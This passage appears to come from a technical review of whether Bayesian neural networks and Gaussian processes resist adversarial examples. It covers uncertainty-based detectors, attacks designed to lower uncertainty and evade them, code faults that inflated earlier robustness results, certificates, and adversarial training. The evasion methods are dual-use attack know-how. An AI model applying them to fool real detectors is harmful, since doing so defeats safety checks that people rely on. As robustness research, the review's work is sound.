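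ReLU units prevent the random effects from cancelling in the average. Suppose a unit receives an input of 1 from the digit itself, and brightening the corners adds a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The unit cuts negative inputs to zero, so its average output rises from 1 to 1.76. This is compatible with the cancellation argument, because the average has zero slope when the corners are black and changes only once they are brightened by a finite amount.

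Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes the unused weights towards zero, so a single network largely ignores the corners. Ensembles average such networks, and dropout is a modified form of the same training, so both are protected in the same way. The problem arises for any direction in which the training images do not vary, not just for black pixels, and a similar result holds for the small patches that a convolutional network processes. At the highest level of pixelation, HMC's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 44%, compared with 69% for a single network.

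This counts against Carbone and colleagues' version of the Bayesian defence, since the averaged prediction often loses the right label. It counts less against Gal and Smith's, because the weights that the data leave random are what make the networks disagree. A BNN that mislabels a foggy digit with a probability of 0.4 meets their standard, but accuracy alone does not distinguish that mistake from a confident one. The corruptions are also random and generally much larger than adversarial changes.

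Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior that gives first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training inputs barely vary. With this prior, HMC was competitive with ensembles on many corruptions, though a single network still did better than HMC on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. The prior can also weaken a defence that rejects inputs on which the networks disagree. If no network's output depends on the corner pixels, changing those pixels cannot cause disagreement, and a digit with strange corners gets the same confident label as before. That label is right if the digit is still legible, but strange corners can no longer help the model detect meaningless inputs.

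### How far sampling reaches in 2026

Sampling now takes much less compute than it did in these HMC experiments. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) described existing samplers as considerably slower than ordinary training, even for small networks, and introduced a method up to ten times faster than a standard self-tuning version of HMC. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, estimate that sampling now takes about as much compute as the training run that supplies its starting point, compared with 10 or 100 times as much for older methods.

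Most applications use networks with millions of weights. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, sampled networks with 11 and 22 million weights, which predicted image classes at least as well as ensembles of ordinary networks. The largest example that Sommer and Rügamer list is a sampler for 218 million of the 8 billion weights of the language model Llama 3. It raised the score for detecting unfamiliar inputs from 0.80 to 0.95.

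These samplers are fast partly because they estimate gradients from small batches of data and omit the correction step that makes HMC exact in the limit, so they lack the exactness that made HMC a reference. Sommer and colleagues replace the correction with a rule that discards steps with unusually large numerical errors, and they acknowledge that some bias remains. The chains start from trained networks and stay near them, and Sommer and Rügamer call exploring the rest of the posterior a core unsolved problem. A short chain may also keep the small unused weights of its starting network, which would make its predictions more robust to noise than the exact posterior's but less uncertain away from the data.

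Many practitioners still use approximations that need less computation. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (November 2026) compares mean-field inference, the Laplace approximation and methods that represent the posterior with a limited set of networks.

Another approach works with functions instead of weights. The package *laplax* (2025) includes FSP-Laplace, a 2024 method that places a GP prior directly on the network's functions and then fits a Laplace approximation. A user could choose an RBF kernel, whose uncertainty does rise away from the data. But D'Angelo and Henning's objection to function-space priors applies here too, since such methods enforce the prior only on a chosen set of inputs. The approximation can also fail. *Near-Optimal Approximations for Bayesian Inference in Function Space* (2025) warns that the most common approximation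 for large GPs has no general guarantee of quality and suits only posteriors that are themselves close to a GP.

### Which failures better inference would fix

Gal and Smith are right to blame the approximate inference method for overconfidence between clusters of data. With the same networks and priors, HMC and the exact GP showed uncertainty there, but the methods that needed less compute lost it. They are probably also right to blame the inference method for the holes in dropout uncertainty, although they looked for holes in HMC's uncertainty only among images that their decoder could produce.

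Other failures remain under near-exact inference. ReLU networks can make confident predictions far from the data even with an exact posterior, and D'Angelo and Henning conclude that the limitations of BNNs are "not solely explained by the use of approximate inference". Random weights in unused directions are a property of the exact posterior, so better sampling reproduces them more accurately. Feng and colleagues' attacks also succeeded against networks trained with HMC.

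D'Angelo and Henning criticise testing new inference methods by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs, because this suggests that the true posterior would detect them best. SGLD outperforms HMC on corrupted images, which shows that a method can score well where it departs from the posterior. More accurate sampling can therefore help provide Gal and Smith's uncertainty only if the prior implies it.

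## What well-designed attacks find

The Bayesian defence works only while the networks in the posterior make different predictions for altered images. An attacker can therefore search for a single change that pushes most of the networks towards the same wrong class.

### Early detectors based on dropout

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), Feinman, Curtin and colleagues built two tests for altered images. The first runs an image through a dropout network 50 times and measures the variance of the outputs. Smith and Gal later showed that this variance is the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information. The second test measures how densely the training images of the predicted class surround the new image in the last hidden layer.

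A simple classifier trained on attacked images combined the two tests. Its detection score (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on photographs of house numbers. But the detailed results give reason for caution about uncertainty. The next table gives the share of altered images that had a higher variance than their originals.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
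| FGSM, one step | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| Iterative FGSM, stops at the first error | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| Iterative FGSM, continues well past the first error | 60.7% | 4.0% |

An attack that stops at the first error leaves the image close to the boundary between two classes, where the dropout networks are likely to disagree. If the attack continues, the networks start to agree on the wrong class. On CIFAR-10, the longer attack lowered the dropout variance in 96% of cases. The combined detector still caught most of these images because the density test flagged them, but judged by dropout variance alone, they would have looked safer than the originals.

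### One change that fools every dropout network

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors, including both of Feinman and colleagues' tests. When the attacker did not know about the detector, the dropout test caught 75% of altered images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. The density test failed on CIFAR-10 even against this uninformed attacker. In 80% of cases, the altered image had a higher density than the original.

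Carlini and Wagner then assumed that the attacker knew how the dropout test worked. Their first attempt treated "detected" as an extra class and searched for images that avoided it. The test still caught 60% of them because the search worked poorly. The variance depends on probabilities, which can change by several orders of magnitude, so no fixed weight balanced the variance against the size of the change to the image.

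Their second attempt left the variance out of the objective. They fixed $K$ random dropout patterns, which gave them $K$ ordinary networks, and looked for a small change that made all of these networks choose a target class $t$:

$$\min_{x'}\; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_{j=1}^{K}\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_j(x')_i - Z_j(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Here $Z_j(x')_i$ is network $j$'s raw output for class $i$, $\kappa$ sets how far the target class's output has to exceed the others, and $c$ balances the two terms. If enough networks classify $x'$ as $t$, networks with new dropout patterns usually will too, and the variance will be low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

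Dropout did make the attack harder. The average ℓ2 size of the adversarial change rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, which is almost enough for people to notice. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the change was still invisible. Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only defence in their study that was "not completely broken", and considered randomisation the most promising direction for future work.

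They also explained that the attack became harder because it had to fool many random networks at once, which is about as hard as fooling a network that the attacker cannot see. But images altered to fool one network often fool another. On MNIST, 90% of the images also fooled a model trained on different data, and a slightly larger change raised this to 98%. Averaging over a posterior can therefore help only to the extent that its members do not share weaknesses.

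### Mutual information on photographs

Smith and Gal tested mutual information on photographs of cats and dogs. They replaced the last layer of a network trained on ImageNet and applied dropout only to the new layer's inputs. They averaged 20 passes for each prediction. The earlier layers were the same in every pass, so the passes could differ only in how they used a fixed set of features.

The attacks could change each pixel by up to 5 on a scale from 0 to 255. The detector had to tell attacked photos from a mixture of unaltered photos and photos with random noise.

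| Attack | Labels changed, dropout off | Labels changed, dropout on | Detection score, mutual information | Detection score, total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method | 52% | 56% | 0.557 | 0.426 |
| Iterative FGSM | 76% | 90% | 0.728 | 0.071 |
| Momentum iterative method | 74% | 92% | 0.657 | 0.048 |

Entropy scores this low mean that attacked photos nearly always had *lower* entropy than ordinary ones, because the iterative attacks had made the averaged prediction more confident. Mutual information still seemed somewhat useful for detecting attacks, but a score of 0.73 is weak for a security system.

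Smith and Gal concluded that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones, although in their table the attacks changed more labels with dropout on. They did not present dropout as a convincing defence by itself, and attributed this weakness to its crude approximation to the posterior. None of their attacks was designed to reduce the mutual information.

### Attacking a Gaussian process's uncertainty

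A GP classifier avoids dropout's crude approximation. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, reported that GP uncertainty reflected the changes made by both existing attacks and new ones designed for GPs. Even simple, unoptimised thresholds on this uncertainty rejected adversarial examples in many scenarios.

A year later, largely the same group reached a much less favourable conclusion. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, made low uncertainty part of the attacker's goal. For an image $x$ they looked for the smallest change $\delta$ that satisfied two conditions:

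$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad\text{such that}\quad \text{confidence}(x+\delta) > 0.95, \quad \text{uncertainty}(x+\delta) \le \text{uncertainty}(x)$$

The network's confidence is in the wrong class. The second condition defeats any detector that sets a threshold on uncertainty, because a detector that accepts the original must also accept the altered copy.

They trained GP classifiers on 750 examples each, for five two-class tasks: spam, two pairs of MNIST digits and two pairs of clothing items. The attack succeeded on every example, though the confidence was often just short of the goal, at about 0.948. Almost all the altered images still looked like the originals. The condition on uncertainty barely increased the size of the changes. For 3s and 8s, the average change was 0.030 with the condition and 0.029 without it.

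This tests the Bayesian defence more directly than the dropout experiments, since the attacker had to produce a confident error without raising the uncertainty. It does not refute Gal and Smith's theorem, which does not apply to GPs whose uncertainty rises too slowly. A GP with a shorter lengthscale might have resisted the attack, though with lower coverage.

Grosse and colleagues then tested the altered images on BNNs, which they had not used to create the images. The BNNs misclassified many of them with high confidence and low uncertainty. By contrast, the BNNs were usually uncertain when they misclassified images from an attack on an ordinary network. An attacker can therefore use a GP as a stand-in for a BNN whose uncertainty is too irregular to attack directly.

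### Faults in earlier tests of BNNs

By 2024, several papers had reported that BNNs were naturally robust. Feng and colleagues examined the public code behind four of these papers, including those by Smith and Gal and by Carbone and colleagues, and found faults in all of it. Some faults made the attacks too weak, while others distorted the measurement of uncertainty.

**Softmax applied twice.** Standard attack software expects a network's raw outputs and converts them to probabilities itself. A BNN has to average probabilities, so its output has already been through the softmax. If the software applies the softmax again, a two-class probability $p$ becomes

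$$\frac{e^{p}}{e^{p}+e^{1-p}}$$

which always lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Feng and colleagues say that this weakens the attack. In the two-class case, however, it changes only the length of the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss, not its direction, and FGSM and PGD ignore the length. The fault probably did little to Smith and Gal's attacks on cats and dogs. With more classes, or when the software averages the losses of separate networks, the direction can change as well.

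Carbone and colleagues used the wrong gradient in their attack. They averaged the gradients of the networks' separate losses instead of taking the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. As explained earlier, this gives too much weight to networks that the attacker has already fooled. The attack in a 2021 paper by Jiaru Zhang and colleagues had a related fault, because it followed the gradient of a single randomly chosen network.

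**Gradients rounded to zero.** Carbone and colleagues' networks had very large raw outputs. Suppose the raw output for the true class is 200 higher than for any other. The other classes then have probabilities of about $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient also becomes exactly zero, so an FGSM step leaves the image unchanged and the network looks robust. Feng and colleagues divided the raw outputs by 100 while searching for altered images, then tested those images on the original network. In the example, this shrinks the difference from 200 to 2, which gives a usable gradient.

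Smith and Gal's code let information leak between images. Many networks rescale their internal values using the mean and variance of a batch of images. These statistics come from the current batch during training, but they should stay fixed at test time. The code left the network in training mode and processed clean, noisy and attacked photos in separate batches, so the detector could benefit from differences between whole batches that would not be available for a single photo.

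**Damaged control images.** Smith and Gal's code also clipped the noisy photos' pixel values to between 0 and 1, although the scale ran to 255. This destroyed most of the content and made the noisy photos nearly identical, with very low epistemic uncertainty. A detector could then score well by ranking attacked photos above these damaged ones. Suppose half of the non-attacked photos were damaged, and every damaged photo had lower mutual information than every attacked photo. A detection score of 0.728 would then correspond to 0.456 on the undamaged photos, slightly worse than chance.

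After correcting the code, Feng and colleagues found that uncertainty was no better than chance at detecting Smith and Gal's attacks, and that mutual information had no advantage over total entropy. They then designed a stronger attack, which first fools the network with dropout off, then reduces the uncertainty with dropout on. It lowered accuracy to 2% and also defeated the detector.

### From 97% to 2%

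The most striking correction concerned Carbone and colleagues' HMC network for MNIST. The next table gives the accuracy on attacked images.

| Network | FGSM, reported | PGD, reported | FGSM, re-test | PGD, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 96.0% | 97.0% | 11.6% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | 93.6% | 93.8% | 51.5% | 0.07% |

The original results already contained signs of a failed attack. The HMC network's accuracy on unaltered images was about 95%, so PGD had apparently not lowered it. Random noise of the same size lowered the accuracy to 85.0%, far more than either attack did. Carbone and colleagues took this as evidence that the gradients vanish. But an attacker can also use random noise, so the network's accuracy under the best possible attack was at most 85%.

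The fall from 97.0% to 2.2% is due partly to the corrected code and partly to a stronger attack. Carbone and colleagues allowed a change of 0.1 per pixel and ran PGD for 15 steps on 500 images. Feng and colleagues allowed 0.3 and ran 40 steps. The table therefore does not show how the original network would do under a correctly implemented attack of size 0.1.

Two comparisons at equal attack size suggest that the faults greatly inflated accuracy under attack. Carbone and colleagues reported 82.6% accuracy under PGD, with a limit of 0.1, for an HMC network on FashionMNIST. Feng and colleagues trained a different HMC network on the same dataset, and it was 6.7% accurate under PGD with the same limit. They also found the same two faults, the double softmax and the averaged gradients, in the code of a 2021 paper led by Matthew Wicker. That paper's HMC network on FashionMNIST appeared to be 40%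 accurate under attack, but was around 6% accurate when attacked correctly.

These results leave the proofs about cancelling gradients untouched, but they remove the main evidence that the infinite limit describes working networks.

### New tests with four kinds of BNN

Feng and colleagues also trained their own BNNs with HMC, dropout, mean-field inference and function-space variational inference, a newer method that Gal helped develop. All four methods used the same small convolutional architecture on MNIST and FashionMNIST. The attacker had full access to the model and took 40 gradient steps, each using the loss of the prediction averaged over 10 networks from the posterior. The final predictions were averages over 100 networks.

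| Method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, clean | FashionMNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.26% | 21.4% | 0.57% | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Dropout | 99.39% | 10.2% | 0.52% | 93.0% | 5.4% |
| Mean-field inference | 99.21% | 2.6% | 0.64% | 92.6% | 5.5% |
| Function-space inference | 99.27% | 41.9% | 0.60% | 92.6% | 5.5% |
| Ordinary network | 99.34% | 37.2% | 1.10% | 92.3% | 8.0% |

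Under PGD, the ordinary network did slightly better than every BNN, though the differences are too small to matter. The three methods that need less computation also failed on CIFAR-10, where a larger network kept 4–5% accuracy, about the same as without Bayesian averaging. With smaller limits, the results varied a lot between training runs, but the BNNs still had no clear advantage. In a 2021 thesis, Arno Blaas had already found no difference in robustness between an HMC network and an ordinary one on the same two datasets.

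If a model must always name a class, this is strong evidence against the idea that BNNs are naturally robust. Gal and Smith's standard counts only confident errors, so to apply it we need to know how uncertain the BNNs were when they were wrong.

### Did uncertainty reveal the attacks?

Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images and rejected those the model was most uncertain about first. They computed the selective accuracy, which is the accuracy on the remaining images, at every rejection rate from 0% to 99%, and used the average as a detection score. They report that a model that classifies all clean images correctly and all attacked ones wrongly would score 87.5 if it rejected every attacked image first, 50 if it rejected images at random, and 12.5 if it rejected every clean image first.

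The best and worst values assume that the accuracy changes in a straight line until half of the images are gone. In fact, if a perfect detector has rejected a share $r$ of all images, the accuracy on the rest is $0.5/(1-r)$, which rises slowly at first. The best possible score is therefore

$$\int_0^{1/2}\frac{0.5}{1-r}\,dr + \frac12 = \frac{\ln 2}{2} + \frac12 \approx 0.847$$

or 84.7, and the worst is 15.3. This matters because some of the reported scores are almost exactly at this lower limit.

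Feng and colleagues used PGD and a two-stage attack called PGD+. PGD+ takes 40 steps to make the predicted label wrong, then 40 more to reduce the total entropy, while keeping the change to the input within the original limit.

| Method | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PGD+ | FashionMNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.2 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 |
| Dropout | 24.6 | 27.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 |
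| Mean-field inference | 35.3 | 20.3 | 30.7 | 24.9 |
| Function-space inference | 38.8 | 17.5 | 30.9 | 24.2 |

For the three methods that need less computation, the uncertainty was worse than useless, because the models tended to reject clean images before attacked ones. Ordinary PGD caused this even though it targets only the label. Its loss keeps rising as the probability of the true class approaches zero, so the attack keeps changing the image after the model first misclassifies it, as Feinman and colleagues' longer attack does.

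HMC did much better. On MNIST its score stayed above 50 even when the attack targeted the uncertainty, so it still tended to reject attacked images first. This result does not fit Feng and colleagues' summary that all methods fail and come close to the minimum score, though they acknowledge elsewhere that the approximate methods were less robust than HMC on these measures. On FashionMNIST, HMC also fell below chance but still scored well above the other methods.

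The average negative log-likelihood, which is high when a model gives the true class a very low probability, also favors HMC. On MNIST under PGD+, it was 4.5 for HMC and between 10.0 and 10.8 for the other methods, so HMC's errors were less extreme. Still, a score of 60.2 is far from immunity, and neither measure gives the share of attacked images for which a wrong class had a probability above 0.9, which Gal and Smith's definition requires.

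### Unfamiliar images that look familiar to the model

Feng and colleagues also tested something close to Gal and Smith's garbage images by mixing pictures of clothing with MNIST digits. The attacker changed only the clothing pictures, to make the digit classifier less uncertain about them.

Before the attack, all four BNNs separated digits from clothing almost perfectly, with scores of about 84. Afterwards, HMC scored 47.2 and the other methods scored between 15.5 and 20.0. The model using function-space inference did worst and was more certain about nearly all of the altered clothing than about real digits. The methods other than HMC scored even lower, between 15.2 and 15.3, at separating CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers.

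The same could happen to the GPs that scored well in D'Angelo and Henning's tests, which used only ordinary unfamiliar images.

### How strong is the evidence against HMC?

Feng and colleagues' HMC run was short. They trained a network with about 100,000 parameters on 10,000 MNIST images, discarded the first 100 HMC samples and kept the next 100. They report its test accuracy as about 96% in their appendix but 99.26% in their main table, which is one sign of trouble.

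Each sample took 20 steps of size 0.001, and the whole run took 4,000 steps. Izmailov and colleagues' HMC run on CIFAR-10 took about 70,000 steps per sample. With the usual settings for HMC, a weight that the data do not constrain would move by about 0.02 between samples and about 0.2 over 100 samples. If the prior standard deviation is 1, the exact posterior for such a weight is about five times as wide as that 0.2. The sampled networks may therefore have been too similar, and a longer run might have made them disagree more on attacked images.

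But the attack may also have been weaker than it could have been. It used 10 networks per step, although the final prediction averaged 100. A better attack might have removed the remaining signal on MNIST. Feng and colleagues did not try to drive the accuracy to zero, and they leave open how robust larger HMC networks are.

The network was also a standard ReLU network, without the symmetries or RBF-like uncertainty of Gal and Smith's idealised model. Its failure is evidence that an ordinary BNN does not meet the theorem's conditions, even with relatively careful inference, but it does not test a model designed to meet them.

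Feng and colleagues did not repeat Gal and Smith's HMC experiment on Manifold MNIST either. The faults they found were in the code for Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs experiment. The attack in the HMC experiment was also weak, because it used only one randomly drawn network at a time, so its success rates of 14% and 32% are lower limits on what an attacker could achieve.

### Attacks on the whole prediction

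PGD+ alternates between two goals and relies on trial and error to combine them. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, developed a more general method that lets the attacker choose what the model should predict. In the first version, the attacker picks a quantity $g$, such as the predicted class, and a target value $G^*$ for its average:

$$\min_{x'} \left\| \mathbb{E}[g(x', y)] - G^* \right\|^2$$

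If $\mu(x')$ is the average, the gradient is $2(\mu(x') - G^*)^\top \nabla\mu(x')$. Both factors are averages over the posterior. The attacker estimates them from separate samples because using the same samples for both would bias the product. The method needs only samples from the posterior, so it works with both HMC and variational inference.

In the second version, the attacker specifies a target distribution over the outputs and makes the model's prediction match it as closely as possible. The target might be complete certainty about one class, or equal probabilities for all ten classes. The gradient now contains a ratio of two posterior averages, and a simple estimate of a ratio is biased. Arce and colleagues correct the bias by combining estimates from samples of different sizes.

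They tested both versions on a small BNN with two hidden layers of ten units each, trained on MNIST with variational inference. The unfamiliar images were letters from A to J. Without an attack, the model's entropy was generally low for digits and high for letters. An ℓ2 change of only 0.5 almost eliminated this difference, whereas the usual limit for MNIST is 8.4.

Raising the entropy of digits was easier than lowering the entropy of letters. Higher entropy does not create an adversarial example in Gal and Smith's sense, because the model becomes uncertain rather than confidently wrong. But it would make a system that rejects uncertain inputs reject valid ones, and the theorem offers no protection against that.

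One of Arce and colleagues' simpler examples behaved as the Bayesian argument predicts. They fitted a linear regression with two inputs to ten data points, then tried to quadruple the predictive variance by changing an input that lay among the data. A change of size 1 was not enough, and most of the changes that raised the variance led away from the data. Uncertainty in this model does grow with distance from the data, but the attack was designed to increase uncertainty.

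Hiding the model gives limited protection. In a test on wine-quality data, an attacker who did not know the BNN's architecture did nearly as well as one who knew everything. An attacker with only a third of the training data did worse but still moved the prediction most of the way to the target.

Arce and colleagues cite Feng and colleagues as evidence that Bayesian methods do not guarantee robustness, but describe the subject as still under "foundational debates". Their own classification results strengthen the case against variational BNNs but add no evidence about HMC, because the network they attacked on MNIST had only an approximate posterior.

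## Robustness that is trained in or certified

Feng and colleagues tested whether BNNs are *inherently* robust. A BNN that isn't may still become robust if it is trained on attacked images. Researchers may also be able to prove, for one trained model and one input, that no small change to the input alters the prediction. Such a proof, called a certificate, covers every input in a stated region, including those that no attack has tried.

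### Certificates for Gaussian processes

Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, bound a GP classifier's output over a whole box of inputs, for example all images that differ from a given one by at most 0.1 in each of ten pixels. Their method has three steps:

1. Find limits on the posterior mean and variance over the box. Both depend on kernel values between the input and the training points, so simple upper and lower limits on each kernel value lead to limits on the mean and variance.
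2. Turn these into limits on the class probability.
3. If the limits are too loose, split the box in two and repeat the calculation for each half. This is called branch and bound. It reaches any chosen precision in finitely many steps.

For a classifier that uses the curve $\Phi$, the second step has a simple formula. The probability of class 1 anywhere in the box is at least

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_L}{\sqrt{1+v}}\right)$$

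where $\mu_L$ is the lower limit on the mean. Variance pulls a prediction towards one half, so the worst case for $v$ is its upper limit if $\mu_L$ is positive and its lower limit if $\mu_L$ is negative.

In a simple example, a GP on a line has an RBF kernel with a prior variance of 1 and a lengthscale of 1. It has noise-free observations of 3 at position 0 and −3 at position 3, and positive values mean class 1. An attacker starts at position 1, where the model gives class 1 a probability of 0.87, and can move up to one unit in either direction. The mean falls from 3 at position 0 to −1.43 at position 2, and the variance is lowest at position 0, where it is zero. The formula combines the lowest mean with the lowest variance, although they occur at opposite ends of the interval, and gives $\Phi(-1.43) = 0.076$. Under this bound, the wrong class could therefore have a probability of up to 0.924.

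Splitting the interval at 1 gives a tighter bound. The mean is positive throughout the left half. In the right half the variance is never below 0.616, so the bound becomes $\Phi(-1.43/\sqrt{1.616}) = 0.13$, and the wrong class has a probability of at most 0.87. This is below Gal and Smith's threshold of 0.9 for a confident error, so one split is enough to prove that the model makes none. The label itself cannot be certified, because the attacker can change the predicted class by moving past 1.5.

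With two classes, the label depends only on the sign of the mean, so certifying it doesn't require the variance. Ruling out confident errors where the mean has the wrong sign requires a lower limit on the variance. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so Patanè and colleagues compute a looser limit by solving a series of linear programs. The upper limit is easier to compute because it takes only one convex optimisation.

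### How far the GP certificates reach

The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of pixels the attacker may change. Halving the range of each of ten pixels gives 1,024 boxes, and halving the range of all 196 pixels in a 14 × 14 image gives about $10^{59}$. Patanè and colleagues therefore shrank MNIST images to 14 × 14, trained on 1,000 of them, and let the attacker change only small patches, such as ten pixels in an image of an 8. Changing ten pixels by 0.15 each is an ℓ2 change of at most 0.47, compared with up to 8.4 for the usual MNIST attacker.

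Even at this scale, the certificates showed that attacks can miss adversarial examples. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, describes a gradient attack on GPs that failed on two digits even when it could set the chosen pixels to any value. Branch and bound found adversarial examples for both. The attack relies on a linear approximation, and on one artificial dataset the gradient pointed away from the boundary between the classes.

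Blaas and colleagues also compared two approximations to the GP posterior, using HMC as the reference. Expectation propagation, which fits the mean and variance globally, was closer to HMC than the Laplace approximation on all three datasets. Its class probability also varied less within a box, by a factor of about five on the artificial data and on the digits 3 and 8. This difference was smallest on spam, where the two approximations were almost equally close to HMC. Patanè and colleagues interpret these results as support for Carbone and colleagues' claim that an accurate posterior is robust.

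I think this is weak support. The comparison involves two approximations and a few small datasets. The measure also gives high scores to steady probabilities whether or not they are right, so a model that always outputs 0.5 would get a perfect score.

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, asked a stricter question: if we draw one function from the posterior, how likely is it to drop by more than $\delta$ *anywhere* in the box? This can be likely even if a drop at any given point is not. In their example, a function is safe at each of ten independent points with probability 0.85, but safe at all ten with a probability of only $0.85^{10} \approx 0.20$. For a GP they bound the probability of such a drop by

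$$e^{-\eta^2/2\xi}$$

Here $\xi$ is the largest variance of the difference between the function's values at the original and altered inputs. The margin $\eta$ is $\delta$ minus both the largest drop in the mean and an allowance for the number of places where a drop could occur. With $\eta = 0.5$ and $\xi = 0.04$, the bound is 4.4%.

Using the kernel of a wide ReLU network, they also measured how much an attacker can raise the variance by changing one patch of a digit by up to 0.15 per pixel. With more training images, the variance near a test digit rose further relative to its value at the unaltered digit, which should make altered images easier to reject. With more layers, this rise shrank quickly and then levelled off. Cardelli and colleagues suggest that this may be why detectors based on variance have had mixed results. They examined only three digits, but the effect of adding layers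 agrees with the earlier calculation that a second ReLU layer makes the function's values at different images more strongly correlated.

### Certificates for Bayesian neural networks

A BNN's outputs are not Gaussian, so the GP method does not apply. In *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) work with the weights instead. They define probabilistic safety as the posterior probability of drawing a network that gives an acceptable output for every input in the box. To find a lower bound on it, they draw weights from the posterior and put an interval around each one. They then check whether every combination of weights in those intervals and inputs in the box gives an acceptable output. If so, the posterior probability of that set of weights counts towards the lower bound.

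Suppose a network has one uncertain weight $w$ and outputs $wx - 0.4$, with positive outputs meaning class 1. The posterior for $w$ is a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and the attacker can move $x$ anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. If $w$ is between 1 and 3, $wx$ is at least 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the output stays positive. This interval holds 95.4% of the posterior. The interval from 3 to 4 is also safe and adds another 2.3%, so at least 97.7% of networks drawn from the posterior keep the class, and the exact figure is 99.2%.

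For a deep network, the same interval arithmetic runs through each layer in turn. A more expensive version uses linear bounds, which are usually tighter. If the posterior is an independent Gaussian for each weight, the probability of $M$ non-overlapping safe sets is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\prod_{j}\left[\Phi\left(\frac{u_{ij}-m_j}{s_j}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{l_{ij}-m_j}{s_j}\right)\right]$$

where $m_j$ and $s_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of weight $j$, and $l_{ij}$ and $u_{ij}$ are the ends of its interval in set $i$.

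Wicker and colleagues report computing useful bounds for networks with millions of weights in a few minutes. They tested the method on a regression task, aircraft collision avoidance and MNIST. An interval of three standard deviations either side of the mean contains 99.7% of one weight's distribution, but the formula multiplies these probabilities across weights, so for a million weights the joint probability is about $10^{-1174}$. For that many weights, a single set containing half of the posterior has to extend about five standard deviations either side of each mean, and every network in it has to be safe. This is much easier if the posterior is narrow, so that the networks hardly differ, whereas Gal and Smith's argument requires networks that disagree.

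Probabilistic safety also does not account for averaging. In the earlier two-dimensional example, each function tilts away from the data line with a random slope, and the averaged prediction never changes class, yet only 45% of the functions keep their class everywhere within a distance of 1. The averaged prediction can therefore be robust even when probabilistic safety is low. High probabilistic safety does guarantee a lower bound on the average. If 95% of networks give the right class a probability above 0.9 throughout the box, the average probability is above 0.855 throughout the box.

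A lower bound may also be low because the search missed many safe weights. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) adds an upper bound by searching for unsafe weights. If the safe sets hold 60% of the posterior and the unsafe sets hold 25%, the true value is between 60% and 75%.

### What a certificate leaves out

Feng and colleagues point out that certificates generally cover much smaller changes to an input than standard attack tests use. Each certificate also covers only the region around one input, so certifying every test digit would still leave most garbage images unchecked.

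A certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same. This doesn't help if the prediction was wrong to begin with, or if the true class has changed, as in Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits.

The proof also applies only to a particular posterior. Wicker and colleagues' explicit formula is for variational inference, and a certificate for that approximation does not carry over to the exact posterior. A guarantee about the full posterior average also does not automatically cover a deployed model that averages ten sampled networks.

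### Adversarial training of Bayesian networks

Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, attacks each training image and then adjusts the weights to classify the altered image correctly:

$$\min_w \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\| \le \eta} L\big(f_w(x_i + \delta), y_i\big)$$

According to Feng and colleagues, only robustness achieved in this way has survived nearly a decade of attacks at the standard perturbation sizes.

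In 2018 Xuanqing Liu and colleagues combined adversarial training with mean-field variational inference in a method called Adv-BNN. The attacker raises the loss averaged over the approximate posterior, and training then fits the posterior to the attacked images. On CIFAR-10 they reported 14% higher accuracy than ordinary adversarial training under PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.035. Roland Zimmermann re-tested the method in 2019 with an attack that accounts for the randomness of the weights, and found no strong evidence that the Bayesian version was more robust.

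Bao Gia Doan and colleagues argued in 2022 that Adv-BNN's approximate posterior collapses onto similar networks. They trained a set of networks with a term that pushes them apart, and added a penalty to make the model learn similar information from clean and attacked images. They reported gains of up to 20% over both ordinary adversarial training and Adv-BNN, again under PGD.

In 2021, Matthew Wicker and colleagues built certificates into training. Their likelihood accounts for the lowest probability that a network assigns to the correct label anywhere in a box around the training image. The faults that Feng and colleagues found in this paper's attack code affect its measured accuracy under attack, but not the bounds computed with interval arithmetic.

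It is debatable whether the results are still Bayesian posteriors. Bayes' rule uses the probability of the observed labels, and the probabilities of all possible labels for an image must add up to 1, but worst-case probabilities can add up to less. If a network's probability for class 1 ranges from 0.7 to 0.9 over a box, the worst-case probabilities are 0.7 for class 1 and 0.1 for class 0, which add up to 0.8. The resulting distribution over weights may be useful, but its spread no longer has its usual meaning, the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data.

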